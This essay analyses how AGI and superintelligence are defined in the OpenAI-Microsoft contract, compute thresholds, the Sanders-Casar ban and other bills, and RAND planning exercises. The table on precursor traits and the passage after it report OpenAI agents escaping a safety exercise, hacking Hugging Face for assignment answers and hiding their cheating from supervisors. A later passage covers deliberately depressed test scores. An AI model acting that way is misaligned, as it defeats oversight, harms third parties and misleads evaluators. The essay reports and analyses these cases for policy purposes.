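Earning $100 billion is a very odd definition of AGI. A company could earn that much by putting advertisements in a fairly ordinary chatbot, while a system that outperformed every scientist would fail the test if competition kept its price close to its cost. But the threshold suited the contract because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before it had a chance to be repaid. It also replaced a question about intelligence with one about money, which accountants know how to examine.

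The test still left room for dispute, because it required only the ability to generate the profits, not the profits themselves. If OpenAI had earned $5 billion and forecast another $95 billion over six years, it could have said that its systems already had that ability. Microsoft could have replied that a forecast proves nothing. That dispute would have been easier to settle than one over the definition of intelligence, but it could still have ended up in court.

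In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The new terms also made less depend on the panel's decision. As Huxiu explains, Microsoft's licence to models and products would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

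The panel removed the most obvious unfairness, but a lot of money still depended on its vote. Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $5 billion a year until the panel verified AGI. If the panel did so in January 2027 instead of January 2031, OpenAI would save $20 billion. The panel would also have needed a definition of AGI, and experts disagree widely about AGI even when they are given a detailed one.

In February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it "remains the same". The passage Willison quotes doesn't give the definition. The companies changed the contract again two months later.

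### Why dates won

The terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April don't require anyone to recognise AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is the same as before, and the total is capped. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI.

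OpenAI gave certainty and predictability among its reasons, and both are believable. Everyone will know when 2030 arrives, and neither company can change that date by choosing a generous definition or disputing a test. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one, so each had a reason to distrust the other's claims about AI progress. Fixed dates remove that conflict and let both companies estimate what they will pay or receive, which matters when they are planning data centres years ahead.

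The drawback is that the contract no longer depends on the event it was originally about. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about four more years, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2033, Microsoft will have lost a licence that the 2019 clause would have let it keep. The companies evidently preferred to accept both risks rather than keep arguing about what "AGI" means.

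The change soon helped them. Huxiu points out that OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive made their announcements about AGI in September 2026, about four months after the clause was removed. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether a remark at a press briefing counted as a declaration, but under the April terms the announcements didn't change anyone's payments.

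### Counting training operations

Legislators use their own countable substitute for ability, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

A common rule of thumb gives an idea of the size of that number:

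operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, just over the European threshold of 10^25. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about a month.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Any developer whose model crosses that threshold has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

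A bill in the US Congress uses the European threshold to impose a much harsher restriction. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the pause would stop developers from training new models of that scale.

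A threshold that is reasonable for one law can therefore be far too low for another. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models get extra testing under the European law, but developers have to stop working on them under the American one.

The end of the pause is also vague, because "fully staffed" depends on how much money Congress provides and how quickly the department can hire people who understand AI. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, without voting for a permanent pause.

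### Putting superintelligence into law

Besides the temporary pause, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, so it has to define the term. Its sponsors have used at least two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Stan describes the bill they introduced on 23 September as requiring that the system beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

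The September revision substantially changes which models the definition covers. A model that matches people at sixty out of a hundred kinds of mental work, beats them at thirty and is worse at ten meets the summary's definition, because it matches or exceeds people over a broad range. It doesn't meet the definition in the bill, because it beats them at fewer than half. The later wording is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence, but it still doesn't specify which humans to use for the comparison or how to count domains. A model that outperforms mathematicians beats people in one domain if mathematics counts as a single domain, but in three if algebra, geometry and number theory count separately.

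Both versions have a second definition that doesn't compare systems with people. The summary covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing the US government. The bill also mentions humanity's destruction. This is the danger the sponsors care about most, but nobody can test for it directly, and if a system proved it had these capabilities by using them, no court would remain to hear a case.

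People in Washington also use "superintelligence" in other senses. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that, in the week the bill appeared, President Trump said he would use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake". A statute can define the term, but legislators who say they oppose superintelligence may still mean different things by it.

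Congress has used broad definitions before without much trouble. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from the U.S. House of Representatives, defines artificial intelligence to include any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human" and any set of techniques meant to approximate a cognitive task, which arguably covers a spelling checker. This breadth does little harm by itself, because a law can attach its serious duties to a smaller, separately defined class of systems.

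A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defined superintelligence loosely to decide what the government should study. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes this as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains and potentially modify itself to escape control. The bill would set up a testing programme so that Congress could base its decisions on "empirical testing", in the wording reproduced by Congress.wiki. If officials applied the definition too broadly, they would evaluate some systems unnecessarily, but a ban with prison sentences needs a much clearer definition.

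### Would the ban cover today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The argument concerns the bill's term "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

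The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development". Roll Call reports three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Reason adds a fifth, the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Evidence about current models exists for all five.

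| Trait | Evidence about current AI |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has about doubled, mostly because of AI, but Google found no significant speed-up in its own |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents escaped from a safety exercise and attacked another company |
| Helping to design weapons | Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its threshold for non-novel biological and chemical weapons |
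| Deceiving humans | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating during the same exercise |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can rewrite the software around them, but it is unclear whether this counts |

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that, in the escape, more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. A system that did this very likely has the hacking and deception traits.

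The research trait is less clear. According to Reason, "greatly" leaves room for argument about METR's estimate of a doubling, but "automate" needs no such qualification. Whether that is right depends on how much of the research process AI has to automate. If one step is enough, programs that tune a model's settings overnight qualify, and researchers have had those for years. No current system is known to qualify if AI has to automate the whole process, since people at OpenAI still choose the research questions and people at Google still steer or contribute to most code changes.

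The deception trait could cover the most systems. A model that can bluff at poker or write a convincing letter from an invented person has the capacity to deceive humans, and so do many small models that people run on their own computers. Casar and Sanders presumably have a narrower meaning in mind, such as misleading the people who supervise the system, but a court would have to find that meaning in the text.

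At the launch, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This fairly describes the pause, which has a lower limit of 10^25 operations, but it doesn't answer Reason's point about the precursor ban. The sponsors made that point harder to answer in their own press release, where they gave as a reason for the bill that today's models are able to "automate research to build smarter AI".

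The sponsors' best reply would be to accept that the ban covers the most capable models. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as holding them to those promises. Someone who believes that these companies have already lost control of their models will not object to a ban that covers those models. Banning precursors also makes sense, because it is too late to ban superintelligence after somebody has built it. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to repair some systems rather than destroy them.

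So Reason is right about the leading models, given how the sponsors describe them. The wording also covers much weaker systems that the sponsors have shown no wish to ban. A legislator could fix this by setting a minimum level of danger for each trait.

Not everyone who wants strong regulation supports the bill. In the Senate in 2023, Gary Marcus called for an AI agency, and he sees a case for a temporary pause. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposed a permanent ban that only the United States would observe. He was responding to the 3 September announcement, which used a broader definition. By contrast, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

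By November, Casar was also arguing for a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. Such a bill would be easier to pass, but recursive self-improvement might still be hard to define. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term just once and doesn't define it. Anthropic has had to rewrite its own threshold for AI research automation several times. A company can revise its policy quickly, but prosecutors would have to work with whatever wording Congress passed.

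### Operations or abilities

Compute limits avoid most of these disputes. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. OpenAI has proposed a limit on perplexity, which would not cover reinforcement learning, whereas a limit on operations can.

But the number of training operations is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse with time. Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of how effective compute grows. After three years, a model that once needed 10^25 operations needs a twenty-seventh as many, about 4 × 10^23, which is far below the limit. A fixed limit therefore misses increasingly capable models. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the limit, and it applies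 to increasingly ordinary developers.

Ranking models by training compute can also put models trained at the same time in the wrong order of capability. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model when it came out in early 2025, yet the company's o3 scored higher on the capability index. A limit on training compute also does not capture improvements made after training. For example, a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without further training.

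A limit on abilities addresses the danger itself, but it is much harder to check. Test results depend on the harness, the tasks and how hard the testers try. Huxiu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found it had tested its GPT-Live system in a different configuration from the one it released. When OpenAI repeated the tests, some results changed by a statistically significant amount, although the model had the same name. A legal limit on abilities would have to apply to the whole system, and someone would have to test the system again whenever a developer gave it new tools.

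Companies also have different incentives when a high score can lead to a ban. They work hard to bring out everything a model can do if a high score wins customers, but the prospect of a ban gives them a reason to test with a clumsy harness, avoid tasks that might reveal the capability, and stop early. Making a capable model fail a test is very easy, so a government that relies on developers' own results would need to check for artificially low scores as carefully as customers check for inflated ones.

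Timing is a particular problem for criminal law because a company can't know for certain what a model will be able to do until it has trained it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company might discover only then that it possessed an illegal system. If its previous model had almost shown a precursor trait, a prosecutor could argue that training a bigger one was reckless. With a compute limit, the company knows in advance whether training a model would break the law.

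The two kinds of limit work better together. Suppose developers release a hundred models in a year, and four of them could seriously help someone make a weapon. A test detects 95 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. Testing all hundred finds about four dangerous models and raises about five false alarms. Suppose also that only ten models cross a compute threshold, including three of the dangerous ones. Testing those ten takes a tenth of the work, finds about three dangerous models and usually raises no false alarms, but the fourth dangerous model is never tested because it is too small to cross the threshold.

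European law lets officials correct for errors in either direction. A model that crosses the threshold of 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can try to persuade the European Commission that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as benchmark results and the number of users, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

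### Leaving it to a regulator

Three proposals in Congress go further in that direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the latest version of the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

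As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act based developers' duties on their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and quotes a sponsor who said the bill would cover only "the handful of companies" working on the most advanced models. A developer's size is easy to establish, and a threshold based on it spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but size is an even more indirect guide to danger than compute. A small company with a very capable model might get lighter treatment than a large one with a mediocre model.

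| Law or bill | Main line | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety plans, incident reports | In force |
| S. 2938 | Advanced AI, with particular attention to superintelligence | Government testing programme | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
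| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Comparison with humans, six precursor traits, and 10^25 operations for the pause | Ban, pause, up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size and most advanced models | Evaluations, power to block models, no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July and since revised, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Newly proposed, not passed |
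| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions | Discussion draft |

The American bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to start again and could change the definitions. None of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

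Unlike a number in a statute, a regulator can adapt to new evidence. It can ask for a better harness, notice when a developer has tested half-heartedly and tighten a standard after an incident. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined many other organisations in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards instead of leaving them to the companies. They argued in their letter that companies reveal only as much as they choose to about what their models can do. That is a strong argument for preferring government standards to the companies' own safety frameworks.

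A law that relies on a regulator's judgment still needs a threshold. Without one, developers have to guess what officials will accept, and that may change with the government. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. As part of that approach, a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop such demands if no law required them.

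When officials can't be sure how dangerous a model is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, The Next Web reported, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If the evidence of danger were evenly balanced, a model would probably stay unreleased under the MONITOR Act and go on sale under Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Anthropic later said that it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

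Putting the burden of proof on developers makes sense where a mistake could kill many people, but it would also delay useful models whose developers can't prove they are below the threshold. The regulator could reduce that delay by publishing the tests it would accept and a deadline for its decision.

The SAFE AI Act would allow the government to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, but officials would still need an agreed way to measure that growth. METR's figure for Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so if the legal limit were 2, a company could be within it by one calculation and well over it by another.

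Most of the Act's measures would also take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold before the regulator could use most of its powers, so a standard based on the models of December 2026 would already be out of date when it took effect.

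## How can anyone plan for capabilities that nobody can define precisely?

Governments and companies can't put off every decision until AGI has a good definition. A data centre or a research programme takes years to pay off, so anyone who funds one now is betting on what AI will be able to do later. They can limit the risk by preparing for several futures, by agreeing beforehand what evidence would change their plans, or by making society better able to absorb shocks of any kind.

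### Decisions that already rest on expectations

Large technology companies are backing Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats it as a case of expectations about AGI leading to construction and demand for power, which supporters justify by the need to stay competitive in a race. Companies tend to name the capability they expect from such sites without defining it. The head of Crusoe, for example, called the company's Texas data centre "the birthplace of AGI". Expectations can't explain all the spending, though, because companies also need data centres to serve existing customers.

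Government advisers use similar language. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission described AGI only in general terms and set no test for when the country had acquired it. The American think tank SCSP (2025) counted at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed at AGI, and noted that the United States had none by that name. Policy researchers are sometimes more careful. RAND Europe (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". This excludes manual work such as plumbing, but doesn't specify what counts as "most", how often the AI must succeed, or how much it can cost.

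Safety researchers also have to choose problems before the systems exist. In its 2025 safety paper, Google DeepMind planned for AI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is unusually specific. In a newer agenda, *From AGI to ASI*, DeepMind's Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) look further ahead and describe superintelligence informally, as a system more capable than large organisations of people. They rely more on a trend in effective compute, which combines three yearly gains: chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together they multiply to about 11, which the researchers round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. A planner can follow this trend without defining AGI, but can't tell from it which abilities the extra computing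 will produce.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has studied what officials might do when they have to act on a claim about AGI that they can't easily check. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the US president during a crisis.

The exercises in this series last two hours and need no preparation. RAND chooses ten to 16 players for each one, based on their careers and knowledge, so six runs would have had between 60 and 96 places. Girven, who works on the series, says the players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) break down the players in a different scenario, Robot Insurgency, in a sister report also called *Infinite Potential*. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 33 were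 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

In Two Moonshots, players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then they learned that a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and wanted direct government support. They had to judge whether the Chinese schedule was realistic and whether the company's threshold meant anything.

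Players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player who thinks of AGI as software that can do most office work might expect years of gradual adoption and see no need to rush. Another who thinks of it as AI that quickly builds better AI might think the government has only weeks. The two could give opposite advice even if both fully believed the same briefing.

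Predd and colleagues found that players who expected AGI to give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

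Players brought their own definitions, so the exercises can't separate the effect of a definition from the effect of the beliefs that go with it. Someone who already fears China may favour both a dramatic definition of AGI and a dramatic response. To isolate the definition's effect, RAND would have to assign definitions to groups at random.

RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios by October 2025, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a later set in which 119 people took part in a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

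Robot Insurgency suggested a way to plan without precise definitions. Its players faced a huge cyberattack without knowing whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible, and the best responses to each were incompatible. They therefore looked for actions that would help in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have compromised.

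### Preparing for several futures

Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts in the same way, to identify futures worth preparing for rather than to set a date to plan around. RAND has published eight such futures. In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI and America's rivals gain power. In "The New '90s", development is centralised and the United States pulls ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

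This approach is most useful when people who disagree about the odds can still agree on what to do. In the invented example below, a government chooses between three plans without knowing when dangerous AI will arrive. Losses are in billions of dollars and include each plan's cost.

| Plan | Loss if dangerous AI arrives in 2027 | Loss if it arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 50 | 0 |
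| Train a small team of AI testers | 20 | 1 |
| Start an emergency programme | 10 | 10 |

If p is the chance of the early date, the expected losses are 50p for doing nothing, 1 + 19p for the small team and 10 for the emergency programme. The small team has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 3 and 47 per cent. An official who thinks the chance is 5 per cent and one who thinks it is 40 per cent should both choose it.

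*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for building up governments' capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. Like Karnofsky, it defines transformative AI by its effect. The argument doesn't use this definition to warn that such AI is coming, and the definition would work poorly for that because the effect comes last. The argument assumes, among other things, that there is a real possibility of such AI within ten years, that its capabilities are deeply uncertain, and that some government oversight is inevitably needed for a technology with such large effects on national security.

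The method's weakness is that somebody has to estimate the losses. If doing nothing and training the small team both led to losses of 1,000 in the early case, the emergency programme would be the best choice whenever the chance of that case was above 1 per cent. Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can justify almost any precaution by pointing to a terrible enough outcome. The harm from over-preparing is harder to see. For example, rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research that people decided not to do.

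Some policies can't suit every timeline for advanced AI. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if advanced AI is coming soon, while waiting to see how it affects jobs makes sense only if it isn't. A government that has to choose will want to know how soon to expect advanced AI.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

A trigger is an observation that planners agree beforehand will make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI shows that it can complete multiweek software projects autonomously, or AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. If either happens, people who had assumed a long wait for AGI should revise their plans. The table applies the checklist for a usable threshold to both examples, except for the date, which a trigger doesn't predict.

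| To be settled | Multiweek software projects | More than half of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Software engineering, but not which projects | AI research, but not whether to count hours, tasks or ideas |
| People | Not stated | Not stated |
| Success rate | Not stated | Not stated; 50 per cent is the share of research, not its quality |
| Cost and speed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools and help | "Autonomously" | "Substantially" allows some human help |
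| Judge | Not stated | Not stated |

AI may already have met the software trigger. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent achievements includes the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That project very probably qualifies if "multiweek" refers to how long people would need, but not if it refers to how long the AI works. One success also doesn't show that AI can do such projects reliably.

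METR's time horizons give a more systematic answer, but the answer depends on the success rate, and the trigger's wording allows either 50 or 80 per cent. In November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50 per cent success, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 50 per cent horizon would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around May 2027. If the 80 per cent horizon was then three to five hours, as earlier models' results suggest, it would reach 80 hours between about February and April 2028.

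The research trigger has the same problem. OpenAI's agents passed 50 per cent of hours worked in the summer of 2026, but did very little of the high-level planning. Sarma and colleagues add that companies might need more automation just to keep progress at its present speed, so even a confirmed 50 per cent wouldn't prove that it was about to accelerate.

Sarma and colleagues offer these examples as triggers for a reassessment rather than a ban, and it is fair to judge them on that basis. They warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response, and point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult benchmarks without any single milestone causing a dramatic change in policy. A false alarm would do little harm beyond a few weeks of unnecessary meetings.

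Triggers are valuable because people choose them before they know whom the result will favour. An official who wrote down in 2024 what would change her mind will find it harder to explain the evidence away in 2027. But she may still act too late if nobody can confirm that AI has met the trigger. Companies hold most of the evidence on research automation in private records and may be reluctant to share figures that could invite regulation.

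Planners can allow for the delay by setting the trigger lower. If a capability doubles every d months, confirming it takes c months and responding takes r months, then

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^((c + r)/d)

Suppose the danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month's work, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If it takes three months to confirm the evidence and six to respond, the trigger should be about 28 hours, almost exactly what METR has just measured. If people argue over the evidence for nine months instead of three, the trigger has to be about 9 hours. A lower trigger means more false alarms, so a long dispute makes the scheme less useful.

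A deadline for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed would help. Planners could name a judge and agree to begin the reassessment if the judge hasn't ruled out a crossing within, say, 30 days. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants American policymakers to develop a technically sophisticated way to track both the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Such tracking would shorten disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed.

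Different policies can respond to different evidence. Following RAND's three stages, Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on demonstrated AI capabilities, and help for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. Unemployment is much easier to measure than AGI, but legislators would need years to improve unemployment insurance and retraining, so they would have to start before job losses appeared.

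### Building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer protections that don't require anyone to notice a threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. People build it in advance so that an accident or attack does less damage.

They list three kinds of "no regret" policy that should help whatever AI turns out to do. Governments can protect institutions such as a free press, build up technical expertise and research on AI's risks, and strengthen specific defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They more cautiously support competition, open models and having several regulators, but admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

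The case for resilience is strongest where many threats depend on the same step. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop that person whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook, so nobody has to decide first whether a model has crossed a threshold for biology.

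They also argue that restricting access to the best models delays the spread of their capabilities by only a few months, because openly available models soon catch up. Limits on release might give defenders time to prepare, but that time helps only if they use it.

People with very different forecasts support much of this programme. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly with people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, reports substantial agreement on policy priorities despite fundamental disagreement about the long term. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress and experts from several institutions, who also looked for "no regrets" actions. Participants broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems gain abilities and don't depend on a single milestone.

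Governments have nevertheless done little. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience depends on Congress, many agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies all doing their part, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies. They concede that the US government isn't known for doing this kind of coordination well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) still called resilience the most neglected defence and announced a research organisation to study it.

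Speed is a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Narayanan also limits his framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) to a world without a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. If AI's abilities jumped within months, a hospital halfway through a five-year computer upgrade would have little protection.

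Building resilience also requires some estimate of what AI can do. A town can build a flood wall without knowing when the flood will come, but it has to choose a height. A power company can likewise prepare for intruders without knowing whether they count as AGI, but it needs to know whether to expect one skilled intruder or ten thousand automated ones.

### When forecasts change what happens

A forecast can affect when AGI arrives, but so far these plans have treated it as an estimate of something that will happen anyway. Predicting an early date can attract money and researchers, which may bring AGI sooner, but it can also lead to regulation that delays it. Predicting a late date can discourage investment or make people complacent.

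The best-known precedent is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who said it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the predicted rate. The American chip industry used it as a baseline for its 1994 roadmap. This is good evidence that a forecast can coordinate an industry, but it doesn't show how much more slowly chips would have improved without one.

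For AI, the evidence is mainly that people cite forecasts as their reasons. The review commission recommended a national programme because it expected AGI to matter, and OpenAI has opposed some copyright rules, arguing that they would hurt the United States in the race for AGI. These statements show that expectations are useful in an argument, but they don't prove that anyone would have acted differently without those expectations. OpenAI, for example, would have had commercial reasons to oppose the rules anyway.

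Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think expectations about AGI could be dangerous even if they are wrong. If each country believes that the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, it has a reason to race. Suppose a government thinks it has an even chance of winning, values victory at 100 and puts the expected downside of racing at 60. The expected gain is only 50, so it holds back. If a new forecast persuades it that victory is worth 150, the expected gain rises to 75 and it races, although the technology has not changed. Frelinger and Mueller would reduce the pressure to race by making the American AI industry more resilient, much as Cold War planners stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

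Two Moonshots gives a limited example of this process. Players began with a report of what China intended to achieve in 12 months, not what it had built. They often advocated more investment and looser energy rules, both of which would speed up American AI. But nothing real was at stake, and no comparison group played without the report.

Regulation could have the opposite effect. If Congress passed one of the proposed pauses because it believed a forecast of AGI in 2028, and AGI then arrived in 2033, the forecast would appear to be off by five years. But without the pause, AGI might have arrived in 2028.

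Forecasts can also distort the evidence that people use to check them. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals, because it reveals what industry believes about near-term progress. But if early forecasts helped raise that money, citing the investment as support for them counts the same belief twice. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

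Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which would reduce these problems. A forecaster might predict a particular capability by 2028 if spending keeps growing and by 2032 if Congress limits large training runs. Legislators could then see how long the limit was expected to delay the capability, and the forecaster would be accountable for a specific date whichever policy they chose.
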